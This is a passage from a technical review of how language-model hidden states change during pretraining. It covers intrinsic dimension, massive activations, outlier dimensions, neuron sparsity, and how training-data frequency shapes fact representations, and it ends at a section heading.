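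The cause of anisotropy is still disputed. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review explanations based on rare tokens, the training objective and attention itself. They also tracked each token's input embedding across checkpoints from after the initial phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 model families, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less around their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and log-frequency. Part of this could be because frequent tokens tend to have shorter vectors and they measured absolute distance. The finding also covers only the input embeddings, before any layer has processed the context.

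In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension during the pretraining of Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. In all three, intrinsic dimension dropped sharply before about step 1,000 and then redistributed across the layers. Scores on language and reasoning tests began to rise quickly at about the same step.

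Lee and colleagues used inputs that make it possible to see what the dimension reflects. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots, each filled from a list of 50 words. In the freest version, they chose all 12 words independently. In the other versions, they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. They also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys its meaning.

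At the start of training, sentences with more independent choices had a higher intrinsic dimension whether or not the words were in order, so an untrained network preserves some of the variety in its inputs. The difference between the freest and most restricted versions became small for shuffled sentences at about step 1,000, but settled at about 25 dimensions for ordered sentences. Training had made intrinsic dimension depend on sentence structure as well as word variety.

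Lee and colleagues also measured linear dimension, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. In trained models, shuffling raised linear dimension but lowered intrinsic dimension. Linear dimension was in the thousands and grew in proportion to the model's width, whereas intrinsic dimension was in the tens and hardly depended on width. Whether unusual text has "lower-dimensional" hidden states can therefore depend on the measure, even for the same model and text.

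### The peak in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured how intrinsic dimension varies with depth, using 20-token extracts from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. Across the layers of five fully trained models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, the dimension rose to a peak and then fell. The peak usually began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, but in OPT it began at about layer 17.

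The peak was absent in untrained models, and the dimension stayed low at every layer when the text was shuffled. The peak therefore requires both training and coherent text. In Pythia checkpoints, Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension grew at all layers as training progressed and that its profile across layers became more peaked.

They also used classifiers to test what could be decoded from each layer. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length or the words it contained, but reached their best or nearly best accuracy at detecting swapped words and implausible sentences. The high-dimensional layers thus seem to hold a more abstract description of the text, though the study did not alter their dimension to test whether the model needs it.

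The layer profile also depends on the statistic. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that effective rank in finished Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models rises through the early layers and then becomes fairly stable. The three phases it describes are stages of depth within a finished model, unrelated to the three training phases of Li and colleagues.

### Local dimension of single inputs

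An average over thousands of texts can hide large differences between them. Domenichelli and colleagues estimated the dimension around each text from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference texts. At layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, the average estimate for 2,000 excerpts was 108, with a standard deviation of 43. The estimate was 44 for a sentence about blood levels of an antibiotic and 199 for a short, informal one, "In other news: I've re-discovered my love for Bismuth".

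To find out what these differences reflect, Domenichelli and colleagues described each excerpt with 46 features, such as its length, its share of nouns and how common its tokens are. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the local dimension from these features. They scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in local dimension that it predicts on excerpts held back from training. A score of 0 means the forest does no better than always guessing the average.

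At the middle layer of Apertus-8B, the relation between grammar and local geometry changed little from the first public checkpoint to the last. $R^2$ was 0.446 at the first, after 210 billion tokens, and 0.439 at the last, after 15 trillion. It stayed between 0.408 and 0.446 at the checkpoints in between. The share of common nouns was the most useful feature at all seven checkpoints.

Pythia's checkpoints capture more of how this relation forms.

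| Pythia-6.9B checkpoint | $R^2$ at layer 16 | $R^2$ at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 512 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| Step 8,000 | 0.479 | 0.396 |
| Step 21,000 | 0.522 | 0.291 |
| Step 55,000 | 0.523 | 0.284 |
| Final | 0.505 | 0.263 |

Most of the increase came between steps 512 and 8,000. Domenichelli and colleagues describe the later changes as refinement, which fits the scores at layer 16 better than the underlying features. At step 8,000, the number of sentences was by far the most important feature. By step 21,000 it had dropped out of the top five, and word length and pronouns were the most important. What the local dimension reflects can thus change considerably while $R^2$ stays similar.

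Removing the three word-frequency features from the model of the fully trained Pythia's middle layer lowered $R^2$ only from 0.505 to 0.504. This is some evidence that local dimension does not mainly measure how familiar a text's vocabulary is. However, the remaining features could carry some of the same information, since technical prose tends to have both rare words and many nouns.

Another check by Domenichelli and colleagues comes closer to a test of familiarity, although they intended it only to show that their results were robust. They compared 2,000 excerpts from the Pile's training set with 2,000 from its test set. At layer 16 of Pythia, the average dimensions were 108.1 and 107.8. Given the variation between excerpts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −2.3 to 3.0. A classifier using nine dimension estimates per excerpt could not tell the two groups apart.

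Including an excerpt in the training data therefore makes little or no difference to its local dimension. This does not rule out an effect of repeated exposure, because a single passage is a tiny part of the training data and the test excerpts come from the same kinds of source. The check does not cover Top-k energy.

### Why "harder is sparser" does not carry over

Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs have sparser last hidden states, but Domenichelli and colleagues found that the hidden states of text that is hard to predict occupy more directions. They measured difficulty by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

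| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.095 | 0.490 | 0.348 |
| Apertus-8B | −0.097 | 0.159 | 0.124 |

The rank correlations between perplexity and local dimension are positive at the middle and late layers of all three models, so less predictable excerpts tend to have hidden states that vary in more directions.

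A random forest that predicted dimension from perplexity alone had an $R^2$ near or below zero. It probably fitted much of the noise, because it had only one feature and allowed groups as small as two excerpts. A smoother model could well do better, so the low score does not show that perplexity and dimension are unrelated.

The results do not strictly contradict those of Jin and colleagues, because sparse hidden states can still vary in many directions. Perplexity also covers the whole excerpt, while the hidden state comes from its last token, usually a full stop. And perplexity is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a difficult mathematics problem can consist of predictable text and a casual remark can be hard to predict.

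Even for intrinsic dimension, whether greater difficulty goes with a higher or lower value depends on what researchers compare.

| Comparison | Less predictable side | Its intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts in one model (Domenichelli and colleagues) | Excerpts with high perplexity | Higher |
| Ordinary and shuffled text (Cheng and colleagues; Lee and colleagues) | Shuffled text | Lower |
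| Five models on three corpora (Cheng and colleagues) | Pairings with high surprisal | Lower peak, weakly |

Surprisal (the logarithm of perplexity) had a correlation of −0.46 with the height of the peak across the 15 pairings of model and corpus (p = 0.09), which could reasonably be due to chance. The contrast between real excerpts and shuffled text is much clearer, possibly because an unusual but meaningful passage gives the model more to represent than a random string, which contains little it can use. If so, dimension would rise with surprisal up to a point and then fall.

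A direct test would measure Top-k energy and local dimension on the same excerpts at the same layer and checkpoint.

### Spread within one document

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how the hidden states of different tokens vary *within* a document. Their measure, the participation ratio, uses the eigenvalues of the covariance across those tokens:

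$$d_C = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the variance is equal along $k$ directions, $d_C = k$. For variances of 9 and 1, $d_C$ is 100/82, or 1.22, compared with a RankMe of 1.38, because the participation ratio gives more weight to the strongest directions.

A second measure is how far a document's average hidden state lies from those of other documents, relative to the variation inside the document. Together, the two measures place each layer at a point, and a document traces a path through these points as the model processes it. The paths of eight trained models from five families entered the same small region within the first few layers and stayed there. Most of 156 networks with random layer weights drifted away from that region, towards either very few directions or very many.

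Song and colleagues applied this method to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using 96 books, papers and government reports. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of later-layer points inside the region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority. The way layers moved the points also changed. With $x_t$ for the position at layer $t$ and $v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$ for the latest movement, they fitted

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t.$$

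Here $F$ is the average push at a given position and $\eta_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how much a movement carries over into the next layer. It was 0.29 in the random networks and about 0 in the trained models. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell to near 0 in the same interval between checkpoints.

The untrained Pythia model (step 0) was also inside the region, but its points were still drifting. A hidden-state statistic can therefore have similar values before and after training for different reasons, so two checkpoints are not enough to describe how it develops.

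Song and colleagues interpret the jump as a phase transition, like water freezing. No checkpoints exist between steps 256 and 512, an interval of about 540 million tokens, so we can't tell how abrupt the jump was. The result also comes from one training run. The participation ratio itself dropped sharply, recovered, then fell again late in training. Song and colleagues match these stages to the collapse, expansion and compression that Li and colleagues reported.

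### Where the curves agree and differ

| Study | Hidden states compared | Statistic | Change over pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last tokens of many texts, mainly last layer | RankMe | Falls, rises, falls; rises again in OLMo 2 7B |
| Song and colleagues | Tokens within a document, later layers | Participation ratio | Falls, rises, falls |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Tokens from Wikipedia, average of all layers | Intrinsic dimension | Rises, falls |
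| Lee and colleagues | Last tokens of template sentences, each layer | Intrinsic dimension | Falls, then redistributes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of short extracts, each layer | Intrinsic dimension | Rises, most clearly in the middle layers |

The early collapse has the best support, since it appears with three statistics and three kinds of input. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report a collapse, perhaps because their first checkpoints came too late. Their results for late training also disagree with those of Cheng and colleagues, even though both groups used Pythia models. The difference could come from model size (2.8 billion versus 6.9 billion weights), the choice of tokens or the number of neighbours used in the estimate. Running both methods on the same checkpoints would show which of these is responsible.

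RankMe and intrinsic dimension can diverge, so late compression in RankMe does not show that the local dimension also falls. Intrinsic dimension can also differ between models with almost the same number of weights. TinyLlama's was higher than Bloom-1.1B's both at its peak and at the end of training.

None of these studies shows that a change in spread causes a change in ability, and Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". Causes are hard to separate in Pythia because several things change together in roughly the first 1,500 steps. The learning rate reaches its maximum after about 3 billion tokens, or 1,430 steps. Intrinsic dimension drops before about step 1,000, and He and colleagues place the main reorganisation of the readout between steps 512 and 1,600. Test scores also begin to improve. Any of these changes could cause the others, or all of them could result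 from the fall in the loss.

More checkpoints from the same run would show the order of events more precisely, but an earlier event does not necessarily cause a later one. Cheng and colleagues suggest constraining the dimension of individual layers to see how language processing changes. To test the training phases in the same way, researchers would have to alter the spread during pretraining, keep the data and number of steps fixed, and check whether n-gram learning or question answering changed.

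## Very large coordinates and inactive neurons during pretraining

Trained transformers typically have a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. A single one of these massive activations can decide how dense a hidden state looks. Suppose that 2,047 of a vector's 2,048 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the last has a value of 100. The large coordinate then holds

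$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 2047} \approx 0.83$$

of the energy. If the others are Gaussian, Top-5% energy rises from 28% to 88%, and the per-vector effective rank falls from 0.48 to 0.0025, as if about five coordinates shared all the energy. A change in density during pretraining could therefore come from a handful of coordinates.

### Growth across the Pythia checkpoints

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) followed these coordinates through the training of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For each layer and checkpoint, they divided the largest absolute value in a text's hidden states by the median absolute value, and averaged this ratio over ten texts. The usual definition of a massive activation requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, but small models show the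 same pattern at lower values.

The untrained models had no massive activations. By the end of training, the ratio reached 83 in the 14M model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model. In the middle layers, it grew roughly logarithmically and was usually still rising at the last checkpoint. It was much lower in the first one to three layers and the last one or two, where it typically peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined.

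One equation with five parameters fits both shapes:

$$f(t) = A e^{-\lambda x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0.$$

The logarithm makes the curve rise, and the exponential brings it back down towards $K$. The curve peaks where $\lambda x \ln x = 1$, which is at $x = 5.7$ for $\lambda = 0.1$ and at $x = 29.5$ for $\lambda = 0.01$. If $t_0 = 1$ and $x$ grows by 0.1 every 1,000 steps, these peaks fall at about steps 47,000 and 285,000. Pythia's training ends at step 143,000, so the second curve would rise throughout training.

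The equation fits very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.984 over 188 layers, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose it to match the shapes they saw and have no theory that predicts it. For a layer that is still climbing, the equation also implies an eventual fall, which cannot be confirmed from the checkpoints.

They then tried to predict the five parameters from architectural features such as a layer's relative depth and the number of attention heads per dimension.

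| Parameter | What it controls | Best $R^2$ on held-out layers |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | Level in the long run | 0.847 |
| $\lambda$ | Rate of decay | 0.664 |
| $A$ | Height of the curve | 0.476 |
| $t_0$ | Time offset | 0.447 |
| $\gamma$ | Time scale, and so when the peak comes | 0.056 |

The architecture predicts the long-run level $K$ well but hardly predicts the time scale. Even the score for $K$ may be too high, because the layers come from only nine models, and the training set probably contains neighbouring layers from the same model as a held-out layer.

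### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio can rise even while the massive activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, observed this in a 51M-parameter model they trained. At one layer, the ratio rose steadily to about 400, but the largest coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then declined.

The "sink" token is usually the first in the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no earlier token is useful, most of the attention goes to the sink token. In Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates of this token's hidden state held 55% of its energy at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. Pretraining therefore made this hidden state far sparser. Familiarity with the text is probably not the reason, because these very large coordinates, called massive activations, stay nearly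 constant whatever the text is about.

McClendon and colleagues also tested weight decay by continuing to train the 51M model with and without it from a checkpoint near the peak. The median absolute value kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual declining schedule. In the theorem from Jin and colleagues, weight decay shrinks the hidden states early and the gradient enlarges them later, whereas in the 51M model growth came first. The theorem and this result do not directly conflict, because the theorem concerns an average over training examples and not the sink token.

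### Whether large coordinates reach the last hidden state

Massive activations usually disappear before the model makes its prediction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through finished Llama and Qwen models, counting each attention or feed-forward block separately. One or two early blocks add the large values to the hidden state, and the values persist because later blocks only add to it. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocks 8 and 10 of 56 create the massive activations and blocks 54 and 55 remove them. In Llama 3 8B, only the last block removes them.

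Residual connections preserve massive activations through the intermediate layers by carrying each hidden state forward unchanged and adding each layer's output to it. When *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed these connections, massive activations still formed in early layers but mostly failed to spread to later ones.

Massive activations probably don't explain the Top-5% energy of 57% that Jin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their measurement was of the last token after the final layer, whereas massive activations mostly occur in the middle layers, at the first token or at punctuation.

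The last layer has large coordinates of another kind, called "outlier dimensions". *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) defines them as coordinates whose typical value across 50,000 texts is among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer. Eight models with 7 to 14 billion weights each had between 4 and 38 in the last layer, with the most in Qwen2.5-14B. None had massive activations there.

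Outlier dimensions could account for the sparsity of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Suppose that its last hidden state consists of a few large coordinates, which hold a share $f$ of the energy, and a Gaussian remainder. The largest 5% of Gaussian coordinates hold 27.9% of their energy, so

$$f + 0.279(1-f) = 0.572, \qquad f \approx 0.41.$$

The Top-10% energy of 67% also gives 0.41. One coordinate at 33 times the standard deviation of the others would be enough, as would 20 coordinates at about 7 times. These sizes are plausible, since the outlier dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B average 8.8 standard deviations above the mean absolute value.

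Under the same model, the large coordinates would hold about 67% of the energy in the random-word experiment, where a stray word before the question raised Top-5% energy to 76%. Combined with the 27% fall in mean absolute value that Jin and colleagues report, this implies that the ordinary coordinates shrank by about 30%, while the large ones grew by 13% to 23%, depending on how many there are. On this reading, the hidden state would be sparser mainly because the ordinary coordinates were weaker, not because the model had moved its activity onto a few coordinates suited to the odd prompt.

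This is only an inference from averages. A distribution with heavy tails and no fixed outliers (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) would give 59% and 71%, close to the measured 57% and 67%. Recomputing Top-k energy without the coordinates that are large for nearly every input would show how much of the difference between prompts remains.

In the small transformers that Jin and colleagues trained on invented facts, even a Top-5% energy of 31% implies that such coordinates hold only about 4% of the energy. This may be partly because these models predict about 20 symbols, whereas outlier dimensions seem to help models handle a large and very uneven vocabulary.

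### A default towards frequent words

In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens. When Macocco and colleagues set the 38 outlier dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B to zero, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%, and it predicted a wider variety of tokens. Setting 38 random dimensions to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts.

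These coordinates raise the scores of words such as "the" in almost every context, and the other coordinates have to outweigh this default when a rarer word fits better. In Pythia-12B, this arrangement took several thousand training steps to form.

| Step | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
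| 16,000 | 22 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 41.1% | 35.7% |

At step 500, the model already predicted frequent words too often, but without relying on outlier dimensions. The number of outlier dimensions then rose quickly, and their effect on accuracy kept growing long afterwards.

When outlier dimensions appear, they probably make last hidden states sparser for most inputs, so average density could change during pretraining for reasons unrelated to familiarity. They could also make the states sparser for unfamiliar texts than for familiar ones. If a model has less specific information about an unfamiliar text, its ordinary coordinates might be weaker, which would leave the outlier dimensions with a larger share of the energy. This would produce the pattern that Jin and colleagues describe, but no published experiment has tested the explanation.

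### Why individual coordinates matter

Rotating the hidden states and the readout together leaves a model's predictions unchanged, so the reason training favours single coordinates is not obvious. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah that attributed the effect to the Adam optimiser and ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision.

Adam's steps depend on the choice of coordinate axes because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. On the first step, this turns every nonzero gradient into plus or minus 1, before scaling by the learning rate. A gradient of (1, 0) therefore gives a step of length 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71) and gives a step of (1, 1), with length 1.41. Plain gradient descent would take steps of equal length in both cases.

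Park and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this explanation. They replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular axes, and their 1.4B-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens without developing the usual outliers. Isolating Adam's contribution would require two runs that differ only in the optimiser.

Using Pythia checkpoints, McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly the gradient favoured growth in the weights that write to each large coordinate, and compared this with the shrinkage from weight decay. The raw gradient effect was about 100 times too weak to sustain the coordinates. After Adam's rescaling, it exceeded weight decay for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. This explains how large coordinates can persist, but not why some do and others collapse, since the rescaled effect was similar for both.

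Chance partly determines which coordinates become large. Three Pythia-410M runs with different random seeds had no overlap among their three largest sink coordinates. In the run that McClendon and colleagues followed closely, however, the final top three were already in place by about step 4,000. A coordinate can therefore have a stable role within one model without having the same role in another.

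Like Adam, the final normalisation acts on single coordinates and influences the last layer. In Pythia-12B, 20 of the normalisation's 39 unusually large biases belong to the 36 outlier dimensions. The training text may also matter. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked large coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to token frequency in the pretraining data. Uneven token frequencies could make a constant default useful to a model, and Adam makes that default likely to settle on a few coordinates.

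### Inactive neurons in the feed-forward network

Researchers also use "sparsity" to describe inactive neurons inside the feed-forward network, which is separate from the sparsity of hidden states. One recent design has 5,632 feed-forward neurons per layer and a hidden state of 2,048 coordinates. Many older models apply the ReLU function to the neuron activations, which sets every negative value to zero. Hidden states are sums of outputs from many layers, so their coordinates are almost never exactly zero.

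*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023) showed that ordinary training can leave most neurons inactive for any given token, and that the effect is stronger in larger models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) measured this inactivity in models with 1.5 billion weights trained on 30 billion tokens. Some of these models were trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the average size of the neuron activations to the training loss.

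| Activation function | L1 penalty | Average active neurons per layer | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | None | 5,632 of 5,632 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | None | 911 of 5,632 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | Small | 29 of 5,632 | 46.2% |

SiLU, the smoother function used in Qwen and Llama, makes many activations small but almost never zero. Counting active neurons is therefore uninformative for the models that Jin and colleagues studied, and a graded measure like Brzezinka's suits them better. The penalty cut the number of active neurons about 30-fold with hardly any loss of accuracy, so this number is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

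Neuron sparsity appeared early in the runs that Cetin and colleagues tracked, with the number of active neurons settling at a low level after about 1,000 steps, or a billion tokens. With the small penalty, more than 30% of neurons were by then "dead", meaning that they stayed inactive for an entire batch of a million tokens. The average number of active neurons was 39 in a 0.5B model trained on 10 billion tokens and 24 in a 2B model trained on 40 billion. Model size and the amount of data increased together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

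The number of active neurons also depends on the token. In the 1.5B model with the small penalty, fragments of web links such as "doi" and "nih", and of contractions such as "doesn", activated the fewest neurons. "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" were among the tokens that activated the most. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the model uses more computation on informative words and less where the next token is predictable.

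Rarer words thus seem to activate more neurons, while Jin and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to have sparser hidden states. Both can be true, because even a single active neuron can change every coordinate of the hidden state. The examples are a weak test of familiarity, since they come from a model trained with a penalty to use few neurons, and the words also differ in how predictable the next token is.

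The first few tokens of a text also activate far more neurons than later ones, probably because the model has little context at that point. A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar prompts should therefore measure both at the same token position, especially when the prompts are short.

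## When hidden states come to reflect how often something was seen

The evidence on familiarity so far relies on stand-ins such as difficulty, fame or an unusual format. With open training data, researchers can measure familiarity directly by counting how often an entity or fact appeared before a given checkpoint. Studies that do this show that frequency affects which facts a model represents linearly and which answers it prefers early in training. However, no published study appears to relate such counts to the density of last hidden states in a transformer trained on natural text, a comparison needed to test Jin and colleagues' claim.

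### Counting what a model has seen

Counts from outside the training data can be misleading. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted how often a large set of entities appeared in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and in the pretraining corpus Dolma, and found a correlation of only 0.29 between the log counts. Popularity on Wikipedia is a better substitute, since *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it correlates strongly with counts in Dolma. But even a good substitute gives only one number per entity for the whole run, and a study of checkpoints requires the number of mentions before each checkpoint.

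Searching for a name confuses some entities and misses indirect references, so Gottesman and colleagues combined three sources of evidence to annotate LMEnt. Wikipedia editors' hyperlinks identify some mentions with near certainty. An entity-linking model uses context to match other names to Wikidata entries. A coreference model then groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so "the team" is linked to "Buffalo Bills" from earlier in the article. The index stores these identities for every chunk of training text, and a chunk's position in the training order gives the step at which the model was trained on it.

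In a test on 1,000 entities, with a language model judging the results, this index found more correct chunks than string searches did for 66% to 80% of the entities. At least 97% of the chunks it returned were correct. Adding nicknames to a string search made the search worse, and the precision of one such search fell to 27%.

The result is $N_t(e)$, the number of times entity $e$ appeared before step $t$. Researchers can use it to compare entities with different counts at the same checkpoint, or entities that reached the same count at different checkpoints. A finished model allows neither comparison.

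Gottesman and colleagues used their counts mainly to study answers. The number of chunks that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the count for either one alone. Larger models were better at recalling facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks, but hardly better at rarer facts. But the 1B model learned some facts it had seen at most ten times and forgot some it had seen more than 1,000 times. For frequent facts, correct answers were associated with text that named both the subject and the answer explicitly.

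In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" before the prompt "The capital of France is" and checked whether the model answered "Rome". At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, the model gave the false answer 58% to 78% of the time. Later checkpoints did so less often, especially when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together. These results suggest a way to test why false passages made hidden states sparser in Jin and colleagues' work. If conflict with learned facts makes the last hidden state sparser, a false statement should raise sparsity most for these frequent facts. The frequency of the true fact should matter much less if the cause is the unfamiliarity of the false text.

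### A frequency threshold for linear relations

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence linking hidden states during pretraining to counts of how often the model has seen something. The paper studies how models complete facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet".

Let $s$ be the hidden state at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ the last hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, so $o = F(s, c)$ for some complicated function $F$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. For some relations, a single linear map nevertheless gives a good approximation for nearly every subject:

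$$o \approx Ws + b, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\Big[F(s,c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\,s\Big].$$

This map is called a linear relational embedding. The averages are over eight examples of the relation, and the derivative measures how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly.

An example with single numbers shows when this works. If $F(s) = 2s + 1$, the slope is 2 everywhere and the method recovers $F$ exactly. If $F(s) = s^2$ and the examples are $s = 1$ and $s = 3$, the slopes are 2 and 6. Averaging gives $W = 4$ and $b = -5$, so at $s = 1$ the map gives −1 instead of the true value, 1. A good fit across many subjects therefore means the model handles the relation in nearly the same linear way for all of them.

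Merullo and colleagues scored each map mainly by its *causality*, the proportion of edits made with the map that change the model's answer as intended. For example, they used the map to calculate an edit to the hidden state for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar", another musician's instrument. They preferred this score to checking whether the map and the model predict the same word, because an early checkpoint that gives the same word after every prompt would pass that check easily.

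To get the counts, the researchers searched the roughly 2 trillion training tokens of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, for about 10,000 subjects and objects. They counted two terms as co-occurring if both appeared in the same training sequence, where the model could have processed them together. They then fitted a map for each of 24 relations at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. They also tested GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, but only after its training had finished and with co-occurrences counted across whole documents.

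Across relations and checkpoints, the correlation between average subject-object co-occurrence and causality was 0.82. Causality correlated less strongly with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). It averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

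The threshold seems to matter more than the stage of training. Relations above it had high scores even at the first checkpoint, after about 2% of the tokens. If the pairs in a relation co-occur 50,000 times on average, spread evenly over the whole run, they pass the threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences by 41 billion tokens, and OLMo-7B should already represent the relation linearly. A relation whose pairs average 1,000 co-occurrences in total reaches the threshold only at the end of the run.

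These thresholds apply to averages over a relation, so they do not predict when a model will learn a particular fact. Relations also differ in ways other than frequency. Countries and their capitals, for example, appear often but may also be easier to represent linearly. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make causal claims without pretraining models on altered data.

A model can also complete a relation accurately without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and causality was 44%. Yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included worked examples.

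Merullo and colleagues also predicted frequency from the quality of the linear maps. For relations left out of the fitting, their estimates of how often an object had appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. A predictor fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J was that close 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's probabilities and accuracy. From GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

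Jin and colleagues measure the density of this same last hidden state, $o$, but a linear map can work well whether or not $o$ is dense. Rotating the last hidden states and the readout together can completely change Top-k energy, but the map works just as well if $W$ and $b$ are rotated too. The study therefore shows that exposure affects how hidden states encode facts, but not whether it makes those states denser or sparser.

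### Picking the more frequent entity

Frequency also affects how models answer questions early in training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times France's area, but the pretraining corpus mentions France about three times as often.

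They identified three phases. A model first tends to choose the entity it has seen more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally, if it learns the task, the correct one. To detect the phases, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices at each checkpoint. Its inputs were the log ratio of the two entities' counts so far, the log ratio of their true values, and a constant that captures any preference for the first or last position. They measured the importance of each input by how much the regression's accuracy fell without it.

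Small models with 163 million weights did not learn the task from natural text alone, so Chan and colleagues added example comparisons to their training data. The frequency phase was nearly the same in every run, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. What followed depended on the share of added examples:

| Share of added examples | After the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | A lasting preference for one position |
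| 0.1% | A short position phase, then correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

In natural text, a few countries account for most mentions. Chan and colleagues also trained models on text selected so that all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and the models learned to compare correctly sooner. This is evidence that the training data causes the phase, although selecting different text also changes the topics it covers.

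The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models trained without added examples. The 1B and 7B models stayed in the position phase, while the 13B model began to compare countries correctly after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion. At the 32B model's first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine where the correct answer is the entity with the *smaller* value. Choosing the more frequent entity is usually wrong in those nine versions, so partial knowledge of the answers cannot explain the preference for frequent entities.

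All of this evidence comes from the models' choices, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether any hidden state tracks entity frequency. The early preference for common names may not require such a state. During the early collapse that Li and colleagues found, last hidden states may differ so little between prompts that the readout gives common names higher logits in every context. For example, if the logit is always 2 for "France" and 1 for "Brazil", a model choosing between the two gives "France" a probability of 73%, whatever the question. Comparing the two names' logits after an unrelated prompt would show how much of the preference comes from this general bias.

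### Following features across checkpoints

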